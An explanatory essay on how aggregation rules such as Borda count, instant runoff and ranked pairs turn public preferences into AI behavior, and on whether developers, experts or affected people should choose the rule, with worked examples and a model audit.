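# Who should choose the rule that turns public input into AI behavior: developers, experts or the people affected

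## How an aggregation rule shapes what an AI does

Companies that build AI systems train them partly on people's opinions about how the systems should behave, and some now ask the public for those opinions. People disagree, and one system cannot follow all of them at once, so their views have to be combined using an aggregation rule. Such a rule takes many people's preferences or judgments and returns one collective choice or ranking, as majority voting does. Social choice theory, the study of these rules, began in eighteenth-century France with Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who defended different rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats their disagreement as a forerunner of debates that are still open.

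### Where public input enters

Most human opinion reaches a chatbot through ratings of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, and trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method assumes raters share one standard and treats conflicting choices as noise around it. The assumption is harmless when people largely agree, but when they hold different values, giving each answer a single score sets a trade-off between those values, whether or not anyone intended one.

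*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions the grant less. Most users gain a little, but the poorer ones lose information they need to work out how to pay for college. The training method produced this trade-off without anyone at the company choosing it. The paper proves that the method ranks answers by a version of the Borda count, which is described below.

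Developers can also use ratings to revise a written document. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which the ideal behavior is a matter of opinion, ranked four candidate answers to each, and explained the ranking. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the results into proposed amendments to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside.

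In other projects people vote on the principles themselves. In a training method called Constitutional AI, a model judges candidate answers against a written list of principles, the constitution, and those judgments replace many of the human ratings. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) drew such a list from an online consultation run by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to use Polis, a platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Participants cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, abusive and irrelevant statements, 275 remained.

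To choose which of the 275 statements should go into the constitution, Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. They gave each statement a "group-aware consensus" score, which is the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. They then took statements in order from the highest score until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which set the cutoff score at 0.723.

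Multiplying the groups' agreement rates can rank statements differently from a plain count of agreement. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other. A statement that wins 98 percent of the large group and 70 percent of the small one has 89 percent support overall, but it scores 0.69 and is left out. A statement that wins 86 percent of each group has less support overall, but it scores 0.74 and is included. Huang and colleagues had a respectable reason for using the product, which was to protect smaller groups from a "tyranny of the majority". They also list alternatives. They could have set a different cut-off, or kept every statement and let its score determine how often training drew on it.

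Choices like these affect how the finished model behaves. The public constitution included a principle asking for the response that is "least scary", and the model trained on that constitution declined to tell a scary story about death. An otherwise identical model trained on Anthropic's constitution told the story. A statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare were both left out because they lacked agreement across the two groups. Huang and colleagues did not train two models on the same votes under different rules, so I am inferring that the rule changes the model's answers by determining which principles it is trained on. Both steps seem plausible to me, but the experiment tested only whether different principles change the answers.

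Giving each user their own assistant would remove only some of the need to combine people's views. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, compare this option to a dinner party that cannot agree on a restaurant and splits up. Sometimes that is sensible, and OpenAI does invest in personalization. But OpenAI also notes that a model's defaults are powerful, and somebody has to set the limits within which users may adjust them. A government that adopts one system for all its citizens cannot give each of them a different one. Some preferences also concern what other people receive. For example, a person who does not want strangers to get bomb-making instructions gains nothing from a private assistant that refuses to supply them. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls such preferences "nosy" and finds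 them everywhere in AI. Views therefore still have to be combined, and the results bind people who voted the other way. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes this point about the Polis constitution, whose principles govern the model even for users who rejected them.

### One set of ballots, three winners

In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options, A, B and C. Suppose these are possible responses to a user who asks an assistant for a persuasive essay on one side of the abortion debate. The assistant could decline (A), write the essay as asked (B), or write it and add the other side's main arguments (C).

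| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

This table is a profile: the full list of everyone's preferences over the options at hand.

The Borda count gives an option two points for each person who ranks it first, one for each who ranks it second, and none for each who ranks it last. A gets 20 points from eight first places and four second places, B gets 24 from nine and six, and C gets 25 from six and thirteen. C wins, so the assistant writes the essay with the other side's arguments attached. C has the fewest first places but also the fewest last places, with four.

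In each round, instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to each voter's next choice. C has six first places, against eight for A and nine for B, so C is eliminated first. Four of its ballots pass to A and two to B. A wins by 12 to 11, so the assistant declines.

Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, so they do not give a ranking. The rule drops the narrowest one, A's one-vote win over B, which leaves B ahead of C and C ahead of A. B wins, so the assistant writes the essay as asked.

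All three counts use the same preferences, but Borda ranks the options C, B, A and instant runoff ranks them A, B, C. None of the winners can be defended to the losers as the majority's choice, because each loses a head-to-head contest to another option. Fifteen people prefer the essay with additions (C) to declining (A), 13 prefer the plain essay (B) to the essay with additions, and 12 prefer declining to the plain essay.

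The profile is contrived, and on many questions people agree enough that any sensible rule would give the same answer. Huang and colleagues found little polarization across their 275 statements. The choice of rule matters most on contested requests. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreements among its participants revealed cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone.

### Why no rule wins on every count

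One way to choose between rules is to list the properties a good rule should have and check which rules have them. Two properties are widely accepted, and *A voting theory primer for rationalists* includes both in the minimal set that theorists require of a democratic method.

An anonymous rule treats all voters alike, so swapping two voters' ballots changes nothing. Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs are all anonymous. Anonymity excludes giving some voters extra weight. If two of the nine people who ranked B first were specialists in political speech and the developer counted their ballots twice, instant runoff would instead elect B, by 13 to 12. Conitzer and colleagues do not rule out such weighting, since some raters have more experience than others, and they leave open whether the norms of democratic voting should carry over to AI development.

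A neutral rule treats all options alike, so renaming the options only renames the result. A rule that protects the status quo is not neutral. Suppose the assistant keeps its current behavior unless at least two thirds of the 23 people, meaning 16, prefer a particular alternative. The largest majority in the profile is 15, so the assistant will keep doing what it does now, whether that is declining such requests or writing the essay, and whoever set that behavior has in effect decided the outcome.

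The contentious property is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Borda fails it. If two of the four people in the profile who rank the options A, B, C move B above A, B gains two points, reaches 26 and overtakes C, which still has 25. The collective ranking of B and C flips even though all 23 people still rank those two as before. Instant runoff and ranked pairs also fail the requirement, under other small changes to the same table.

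Borda has a related weakness that matters more for chatbots than for elections. If the list gains a fourth option, a light rewording of B that everyone ranks just below B, Borda awards three, two, one and zero points, and the totals become 47 for B, 35 for C, 32 for A and 24 for the rewording. B now wins, though nobody's opinion has changed. Instant runoff still elects A, and ranked pairs still elects B. Conitzer and colleagues note that near-duplicates should be common among chatbot responses, so the way the list of options is drafted can decide a Borda count.

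If only two behaviors were possible, majority rule would come close to having all the good properties. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule for two options that accepts every profile, treats all voters alike and both options alike, and responds to a change of votes in the right direction. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible profile into a collective ranking while also following unanimous preferences, satisfying independence of irrelevant alternatives, and having no dictator (a person whose strict preferences always prevail). The economist Kenneth Arrow published this theorem in 1951, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets it out in full.

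Pairwise majority voting, for instance, satisfies independence, but on the 23 ballots it produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Readers of Arrow disagree about how much his theorem proves. Some, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others reply that Arrow asked too much, and that a good rule may violate independence in particular. Neither reading settles which rule to use. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that, in practice, independence must be given up, which makes many different rules available. Choosing one of them means deciding that some failures are worse than others, so Stanford's chapter calls the choice of method a value judgment.

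### What to do, by which rule, and who decides

People arguing about public input often treat three separate questions as one: what the assistant should do when the user asks for the essay, which rule should turn the 23 rankings into an answer, and who should pick that rule.

A person can hold firm views on one of these and none on the others. Someone who wants the AI to write the essay may still accept a refusal because they think instant runoff is the fairest method. Someone who has never heard of ranked pairs may object strongly to a company choosing the method in private. The Polis consultation split these decisions between two groups, with participants voting on what the AI should do and the research team choosing the scoring formula and the cut-off.

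The chooser is whoever decides which aggregation rule to use, and the menu is the set of rules they can choose from. In the example, the menu has three rules, and each produces a different assistant. A chooser who has seen the ballots therefore chooses the assistant's behavior as well as the rule.

The developer, the company that trains and runs the system, usually chooses the aggregation rule now, sometimes without noticing. Experts could instead recommend a rule based on what they know about how rules behave. Or the people affected could choose one themselves in a meta-vote, a vote on which aggregation rule to use rather than on how the AI should behave. There is a serious case for each option, and the dispute is about the last of the three questions, who should pick the rule.

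## The case for letting the developer choose

The argument for letting the developer choose the rule has four premises. Someone has to fix a rule before anyone can combine people's views. Because the developer builds the system, its staff have to write the rule into the training, whoever picks it. The developer can also try several rules and see how each affects a model, which few outsiders have the resources to do. Finally, if the model behaves badly, people can hold a company responsible, but not a thousand anonymous voters.

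The first premise is close to certain, but it supports much less than it seems to.

### Someone has to go first

Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the fullest defense of that premise. Anyone who wants an AI to follow society's views faces three decisions. The first is standing, or whose views count. A driverless car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers gives no standing to the people who live with the pollution. The second is measurement, or how to find out what people think. An environmentalist who drives fast will teach the car one thing if it watches her drive and another if it asks her how people ought to drive. The third is aggregation, or how to combine the answers. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it most, so a persistent minority taught it obscenities that many other people did not want.

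An AI cannot make these three decisions for its designers, because any procedure it uses to find out what society wants already contains answers to them. People can vote on who gets a vote, but someone must first decide who takes part in that vote. Baum's example is women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with men voting for it. His argument works against the engineers he is criticizing, who turn to public opinion to avoid thinking about ethics themselves.

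He then concludes that AI designers must make the decisions. That does not follow, because the need to settle something early does not determine who settles it. In the suffrage case, an earlier electorate of men made the decision. A legislature could fix an aggregation rule by law before a company trains anything. A company could commission a panel of specialists, or ask one sample of users to vote on the rule and another to vote later on the AI's behavior. In each case the rule would be in place before any votes are counted. The company's engineers would still write the code, but they could do so without choosing the rule, just as manufacturers build voting machines without choosing the electoral system.

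A defender of the developer can point out that somebody has to appoint the panel or decide how to count the spring vote. But every chooser faces this difficulty, so it gives the developer no special claim to choose the rule.

Developers keep some of the choice under any arrangement, because outsiders never specify a rule completely. Suppose a law required every principle in an AI's constitution to have support across opinion groups. The developer's engineers would still have to decide how many groups there are, how to find them and how much support is enough, and a small change in a cutoff can change which principles survive. However, an outsider who wrote the general rule could still inspect these details and object to them.

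Baum does not claim that developers have a special right to choose. He thinks consulting society at most reduces how far designers impose their own views, and that their decisions about whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them each need a separate justification.

### A starting point that can replace itself

An older proposal tries to let programmers make the first choice without giving them any lasting advantage. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a future AI far more intelligent than people should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The AI should act only where those improved wishes agree.

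Programmers would write what he calls the initial dynamic, a procedure for working out such wishes. It would also determine what procedure humanity would want in its place. It could then rewrite itself, or replace itself with something that does not extrapolate anyone's wishes at all. Programmers have to supply the first version because, in his words, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." But he calls them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

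These two claims are compatible only if the first version does not affect the last, and Yudkowsky gives reasons to doubt that. His draft included a way of weighing wishes, under which a weak and confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 percent. That is already an aggregation rule, and a contentious one, since Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs all ignore how strongly people feel. Later in the same document he made it optional, because he had noticed that a requirement to compromise is very hard to remove if people must compromise on removing it. He also allowed that different acceptable starting points might lead to different end states or to the same one, and he did not claim to know which. If they lead to different ones, the programmers' choice of starting point permanently affects the outcome, and giving them only an equal vote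 does little to limit their influence.

In the later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky responds to the objection that whoever chooses how to combine people's wishes is really deciding what the AI does. He argues that some choices are still less selfish than others, so a programmer who counts everyone's wishes is not equivalent to one who declares himself emperor.

His second answer is that people who disagree about outcomes can agree about methods. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can both accept that experiments should settle it, and they will find this easier before the results are in. This is a good answer, but it implies only that the developer should choose a rule that other people would accept in advance. A panel or an electorate could also choose such a rule.

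The later account also contains a safeguard that fits badly with equal votes, because it gives the project's contributors a veto that no one else has. The AI would first work out what everyone wants. It would then work out what the contributors would want, weighted by their contribution, and use that result to approve or reject the first. After a rejection it would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that involve using unchecked power without caring about others. A second rejection would shut it down. The safeguard is meant to protect the world from a cruel majority, which is a reasonable worry.

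In 2023 Yudkowsky added a correction to his account, which had drawn on a bargaining model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In that model, each party has a random chance of becoming dictator if talks fail. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this could let a small group of people who truly want to hurt others extract huge concessions in return for holding back. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that anyone who could miss this flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to carry out the proposal. The episode counts against trusting designers to vet their own rules, because someone else had to point out the flaw in the aggregation step.

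### What developers have done with the choice

Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution partly supports the premises about knowledge and testing. Huang and colleagues stopped at 95 ideas because they thought their unmodified training method was more likely to work on a list about as long and dense as the company's existing one. They dropped the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a list of principles cannot give a model a way to report anything. An outside body would probably not have known either fact.

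The team could also measure how the public constitution affected a model, which few outsiders could have done. The model trained on it showed less bias than the one trained on Anthropic's constitution on all nine social dimensions they measured, and the two did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics. But the team compared only constitutions and did not test selection rules. In any case, a developer that can test rules could test the ones other people propose.

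Participants had no say over the scoring formula or the cutoff, and the researchers made other choices as well:

- They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends.
- They wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution.
- They kept about a quarter of the 1,127 statements that participants submitted, rewording some of them.
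- They merged similar statements, so that an idea several people had submitted would not count several times in training.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of aggregation method, the merging and the rewording could weaken the claim that the result represents the public's views. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles in the constitution, so neither the voters nor the researchers settled those trade-offs.

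OpenAI left more to staff discretion in its survey on the Model Spec. It published no formula for turning people's rankings of answers into the final text, so participants had no rule to vote on even if OpenAI had wanted to ask them.

The premise about responsibility depends on what outsiders can see. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that a written constitution is easier for the public to understand and debate than the scattered judgments of paid raters. That is true of the principles themselves, but a reader of the finished list cannot tell which rule selected them or which candidates were narrowly rejected. Huang and colleagues also published the anonymized votes and the code, so a critic can rerun the selection with another score and see what changes. That information lets people hold a developer responsible for its choice of rule, and not only for a bad answer. Even full disclosure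 would not settle whether the company has a right to choose for everyone else, or whether it would choose fairly when it has a stake in the result.

### Rules that nobody chose

In both of those projects somebody at least decided how to handle the public's views, which often doesn't happen in ordinary training on human ratings. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review cases across machine learning in which the training objective works as a voting rule although its designers meant to stay neutral. In the best-understood case, the reward model resembles a Borda count.

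A reward model gives every answer a score. It uses the gap d between two answers' scores to predict how often people will prefer the higher-scoring one, usually with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−d). The formula gives an even split when the gap is zero and near-unanimity when it is wide. Training adjusts the scores to fit raters' choices.

Halpern and colleagues explain why this leads to Borda. At the best fit, the slope of the training loss with respect to each answer's number is zero. This means that the model's predicted win rate for each answer, averaged over the answers it might face, equals that answer's real average win rate. Raising an answer's number raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so an answer that really wins more often on average must end up with a higher number.

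The average win rate is the Borda count in another form. In the example of the 23 people and the persuasive essay on abortion, the assistant can decline (A), write the essay (B) or write it with the other side's arguments added (C). If everyone compares every pair, each option appears in 46 comparisons, of which C wins 25, B wins 24 and A wins 20. These are also the Borda totals, because a voter gives an option one point for each option they rank below it. A reward model trained on these comparisons would score C highest, even if nobody had mentioned Borda.

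The result holds exactly only under idealized conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove it assuming unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, and pooled choices that don't identify who made them. In practice, raters compare a tiny fraction of possible answers, and the reward model estimates scores for the rest from their similarity to answers in its training data. It is therefore safer to say only that standard training resembles a Borda count.

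Three decisions that look purely technical can change the rule or its result.

The first choice is which answers to show the raters. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for any mix of candidate answers, with each answer scored by its average win rate against that mix. Suppose only one candidate in five declines to write the essay, two in five are plain essays, and two in five are essays with additions. If a comparison between two answers of the same kind counts as a tie, B's average win rate is 52.2 percent and C's is 50.4 percent, so B now comes first. An engineer who set the model to produce fewer refusals during data collection would have changed which answer came first.

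The second is how to clean the data. When raters disagree, many developers record only the majority's verdict before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns the rule into Copeland's, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head majority contests they win. On the 23 ballots, each option wins one contest, so Copeland's rule produces a three-way tie.

The third is whether to ask for comparisons at all. A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. In the college-admissions example, suppose that when the chatbot stops mentioning the Pell Grant, 80 percent of customers each gain one unit of benefit and 20 percent each lose ten. The average customer loses 1.2 units, yet 80 percent of the comparisons favor the change. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to numerical ratings by least squares, a standard statistical method, would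 recover the average benefit. That would protect the poorer students, provided people could report the size of their gains and losses honestly and on a common scale.

Even a perfect Borda ranking would not fully determine what the chatbot writes. The last stage of training makes high-scoring answers more likely while limiting how far the model moves from its original behavior, and the developer sets the balance between the two. If the developer gives the scores enough weight, a small gap in scores can become a large difference in how often each answer appears.

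These findings weaken the developer's case as it stands. The argument was that the developer knows its system, compares possible rules and takes responsibility for the one it picks. A company that has never noticed its rule has done none of this. Defenders can rightly say that such a company should start choosing deliberately, but once the rule is explicit, the company could just as well let someone else choose.

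### When the assistant picks the rule

A deployed assistant can also end up choosing a rule during a conversation, when two people ask it to settle something between them. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026), an audit published in August, tested how GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus handle such requests.

Each test case gave two users' ratings of five options and asked for one joint recommendation. In one case, one user rated option C 1 and the other rated it 9, while both rated option D 4. Adding the ratings favors C, by 10 to 8. A rule called least misery, which counts only the lower rating, favors D, by 4 to 1. No other option scored higher under either rule, so the right recommendation depends on the rule.

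Du built 2,000 such profiles, half from randomly generated ratings and half from real film ratings by pairs of people who had seen the same five films. The two rules disagreed in 1,200 of them. In 400, both users had the same favorite, and in the other 400 their favorites differed but the two rules picked the same option. Each model received every profile with three versions of the request, for a total of 18,000 responses. The first version left open who should decide how to combine the ratings. The second reserved that decision for the users and told the model to consult them if reasonable approaches led to different choices. The third told the model to choose a reasonable approach itself and explain it briefly.

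When the request left open who should decide, the models recommended a single option in 93.3 percent (GPT), 97.9 percent (Claude) and 96.1 percent (Qwen) of the cases where the rules disagreed. When the users kept the decision, GPT recommended a single option once in 1,200 cases, and Claude and Qwen never did. The models almost always explained which rule led to which option and asked the users to pick. When the users handed the decision over, all three models recommended an option every time.

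The figure is near zero partly because the models were following the request's instruction to ask. But under the same instruction, when there was a shared favorite, GPT made a recommendation every time, Claude in 98.5 percent of cases and Qwen in 82.8 percent, so the models were not simply refusing to answer.

The models differed much more in what they recommended. The table shows how often they recommended the option with the highest total when the rules led to different options. Nearly all their other recommendations in those cases matched the least-misery option.

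| Model | Generated ratings, decision left open | Generated ratings, decision handed over | Film ratings, decision left open | Film ratings, decision handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Two people with the same disagreement could therefore get different answers from different companies' apps. All three models applied both rules without error in 1,500 trials when Du named the rule, so lack of skill does not explain the difference. The models also do not seem to have settled policies. When Du repeated an identical request, GPT changed its recommendation in 8 percent of cases, Qwen in 10 percent and Claude in about 20 percent.

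The audit covers two users, numerical ratings and a single exchange, so it cannot show what would happen in a larger group or a longer negotiation. The people who rated the films were not trying to agree on one. The request that left the decision to the model also asked for an explanation, which may itself have changed the answers. And someone who asks for a recommendation without mentioning rules may just want a recommendation, in which case the models were right to answer without asking first.

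The audit describes what the models did but does not trace it to any decision at the companies that trained them. It does show that a developer need not choose every rule itself, since one instruction was enough to make these assistants leave the choice to users. That is practical when the people affected are two users in the same conversation. But the rule behind a model's general behavior affects millions of people outside the conversation, whom an assistant cannot consult before each reply.

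## The case for following expert advice

The faults of an aggregation rule are hard to see from its results. In the example of the 23 people and the abortion essay, a user who receives the plain essay can judge its quality but cannot tell that it came first only because someone added a reworded copy of it to the list of candidates. Discovering that requires working out what the rule would have done with other lists and other ballots. Social choice theorists specialize in this, and their proofs cover every possible set of ballots. Most people have neither the time nor the training to check such proofs. Developers' staff often lack the knowledge too, since many companies unintentionally train models with something close to a Borda count. According to this argument, specialists should therefore recommend a rule, and everyone else should have a strong reason before overriding them.

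How much weight the advice deserves depends on how the specialists reach it.

### Choosing properties, or looking for a truth

An expert can choose a rule axiomatically, by listing the properties a good rule should have, called axioms, and then looking for rules that have them. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can satisfy some attractive lists, so in those cases the expert has to give up at least one axiom. Even when the axioms are compatible, several rules may satisfy them all, and *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) notes that the choice among them is somewhat arbitrary.

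The other method is statistical and assumes that the question has a correct answer, which each voter sees imperfectly. The expert specifies how voters make mistakes, then picks the ranking that would make the actual ballots most probable. In Condorcet's version, from 1785, every voter has the same chance of ordering any pair of options correctly. This leads to the rule now called Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences among voters.

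The 23 ballots contain 69 pairwise preferences among declining (A), writing the essay (B) and writing it with the other side's arguments (C). The order B, C, A matches 39 of them, and the next best order, C, A, B, matches 37. If each person gets each pair right 60 percent of the time, the ballots are (0.6 / 0.4)², or 2.25, times as likely under the first order as under the second. The assistant should therefore write the plain essay (B).

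This calculation would be sensible if the 23 people were doctors ranking three diagnoses, but it is much less sensible here because it treats the ten people who prefer C to B as mistaken, and it is not clear what they are mistaken about. They may know what each response contains and care more about balance. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) argues on these grounds that the axiomatic method suits AI better wherever people's values differ. The statistical method also leaves the expert more discretion than it appears to, since a different assumption about how people err leads to a different rule.

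Discarding the statistical method altogether would be wrong, because raters who compare two answers to a chemistry question are often trying to identify the same correct answer, and some of them get it wrong. But someone has to separate the factual questions from the others, and knowing about voting rules helps little with that.

### What experts propose for training

Ge and colleagues apply two axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that when the majority's preferences on every pair form a single ranking, the reward model produces that ranking if it can.

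Standard training can violate both, even the first, which every ordinary voting method satisfies. The proof uses six answers, each described by two numbers, say length and warmth. Three of the answers are long, medium and short. The long and medium ones are equally warm, and the short one is cold. A majority care mostly about warmth but slightly prefer longer answers, so they rank the three from long to short. Everyone else prefers shorter answers and ranks them the other way. The other three answers are near-copies of these, each slightly shorter than its original, and the near-copy of the short answer is also slightly warmer. Everyone prefers that near-copy to the original, the majority because it is warmer and the rest because it is shorter.

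The trained reward model nevertheless scores the near-copy lower. In this example, the model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it has only one weight for length. Training sets that weight mainly to fit the many comparisons among long, medium and short answers, most of which the longer answer wins. The near-copy therefore loses more points for being shorter than it gains for being slightly warmer.

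Ge and colleagues prove that a broad family of training objectives shares this fault when the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features. A model that could give any score to every answer would not have the fault. Real reward models lie between the two, and Halpern and colleagues report that later work has extended the result to richer models. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and the results do not measure how often a deployed system overrides a unanimous preference. Still, they are good evidence for the value of expertise, because no user or rater could have spotted the problem by looking at answers.

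Their remedy, "leximax Copeland subject to PO", starts from Copeland's rule, which counts the majority contests each answer wins. It gives first place to the answer with the most wins among those that the reward model can put first while respecting all unanimous preferences, then fills second place in the same way, and so on down. The rule satisfies both axioms and puts an answer first whenever a majority ranks it first. A leading answer also never loses its place because someone ranks it higher. Micha (2025), one of the paper's authors, concludes in a short summary with the same title that it may be time to reconsider the algorithms developers use when preferences are diverse.

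On the 23 ballots, however, Copeland's rule ties all three responses, so whoever wrote the tie-breaking procedure decides what the assistant does. Pairwise majority consistency does not settle the choice either, because the majorities form a cycle.

The rule also lacks separability, which means roughly that if two groups separately arrive at the same ranking, merging them should not change it. Ge and colleagues show that Kemeny's rule, adapted to reward models, keeps separability but can override a unanimous preference. If they force it to respect unanimity, it loses separability. This trade-off is a mathematical result, but deciding which property matters more is a value judgment, and expertise in social choice theory gives nobody special authority to make it. I would give up separability, and I suspect most people would. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents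 another training method that satisfies both of the main axioms, so a developer still cannot choose between the two methods using those axioms alone.

Other experts would assign each response a probability instead of picking a single winner. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which choose the probabilities so that no other set would win an average majority comparison against them. On the 23 ballots, the assistant would write the plain essay seven times in 11, decline three times in 11 and add the other side's arguments, the Borda winner, once in 11. A theorem supports this proposal too. When each rater supplies one comparison, no method has a better worst-case guarantee for the average benefit to raters, and Borda's guarantee is at least about twice as bad when raters nearly always choose the answer they value more. The theorem does not address whether people should get different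 answers to the same request by chance.

Near-identical answers are a more practical concern. Theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding a near-copy of an option does not change which of the original options does best. The Borda count fails this test, since C lost its lead when a rewording of the plain essay was added. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives an answer less weight when many others are similar to it. If the two versions of the essay share the weight that B had alone, each of C's comparisons with them counts half. The totals then return to 25 for C, 24 for B and 20 for A, provided everyone considers the two versions equally good.

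This is a good fix, but it works only once someone has decided how to measure similarity. They would have to decide, for example, whether the essay with added arguments is a version of the plain essay or a different response. A person who objects to one-sided persuasion will think the difference between the two essays is what matters most.

Some specialists deliberately leave such decisions open. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules for excluding unacceptable options, including AI outputs, rather than choosing the best one. They prove that if each option is judged independently of the others, then under a few mild conditions the rule must be a fixed threshold of approval. They do not specify the threshold, and suggest that some settings may need 90 percent approval and others only 40 percent.

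The experts also propose a rule that lets minorities block an option. With ten possible answers, 30 people out of 100 could block one if they all disapproved of it and all preferred the same eight others to it. Anyone who asks why an answer is missing can learn which group blocked it. The experts have worked out which forms a rule can take and what each guarantees, but they leave someone else to set the level of protection.

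### Letting the data pick the rule

Berker and colleagues try to reduce the expert's discretion in another way. They study rule-picking rules, which are formal methods that take a profile of people's preferences and a menu of rules and return the rule to use. Such a method gives the losers a stated reason why a rule under which they might have won was not used. It also makes it harder for powerful people to change the rules for their own benefit.

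Their own method, Aggregation by Consistency, favors rules whose results would change least if different people voted. That is an attractive aim for AI, where a few thousand raters may represent everyone, and the assistant's behavior should not depend on which raters the company happened to hire. Since there is usually only one set of ballots, the method splits the voters at random into two groups. It applies every candidate rule to both groups and counts the pairs of options that the two resulting rankings order differently, with a tie counting as half. It then picks the rule with the lowest average count over all random splits.

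The example has two candidate rules. Plurality ranks options by how many people put them first, and veto ranks them by how few people put them last. Suppose 30 people rank three answers. Ten rank them X, Y, Z; ten rank them X, Z, Y; and ten rank them Y, Z, X. One way to split the 30 people in half puts six, five and four people from these groups in the first half, and four, five and six in the second.

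| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| First places | X 11, Y 4, Z 0 | X 9, Y 6, Z 0 |
| Ranking by plurality | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| Last places | X 4, Y 5, Z 6 | X 6, Y 5, Z 4 |
| Ranking by veto | X, Y, Z | Z, Y, X |

Plurality gives the same ranking in both halves, while veto completely reverses its ranking. Veto tends to do this under other splits too, because each answer has exactly ten last places overall, so an answer with more last places than another in one half must have fewer in the other. Veto therefore either reverses the order of each pair or ties it in both halves, and its average disagreement is at least 1.5 out of a possible three. Plurality's average is at most 1.3125, even when each group has only two people. Berker and colleagues add that with large groups, plurality almost always gives the same ranking in both halves and veto almost always reverses all three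 pairs. The method picks plurality, which is reasonable because the last places in this profile contain no information about which answer people like better.

They also tried the method on 25 US city elections held between 2008 and 2012, which had between 2,477 and 262,312 voters and all used instant runoff. In 21 of the elections, at least one rule gave identical rankings on both halves in every split they sampled, but it was not the same rule each time, which an expert who recommended one rule for all 25 elections would have missed. In some of the elections, instant runoff was the least consistent rule they tested.

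A consistent rule can still be unfair. For example, a rule that ignored the ballots and always told the assistant to decline would be consistent. Berker and colleagues exclude such rules by requiring every candidate rule to be neutral and anonymous, so the basic fairness comes from that requirement rather than from the method for choosing among the rules.

Judging rules by their consistency can also count against rules that protect minorities. Berker and colleagues compared six ways of combining reviewers' scores for 119 proposals to use a telescope. They measured how much the rankings from two halves of the reviewers disagreed, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. Disagreement was 0.364 using the average score, 0.409 using the highest and 0.444 using the lowest, which was the worst of the six methods. Going by the lowest score lets one strong objection sink a proposal, so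 the ranking depends heavily on which half the objector is in. The least-misery rule follows the same logic, and some people would want an assistant to use it precisely because one person's strong objection counts, a benefit that a consistency test doesn't measure.

Rule picking rules have impossibility theorems of their own. Berker and colleagues define three properties that one might expect of any such method:

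- Reversal symmetry: if everyone turns their ranking upside down, the chosen scoring rule should turn upside down too, so that plurality becomes veto.
- Plurality-shuffling consistency: if everything below first place is scrambled until it carries no information, the method should pick plurality alone, given enough ballots.
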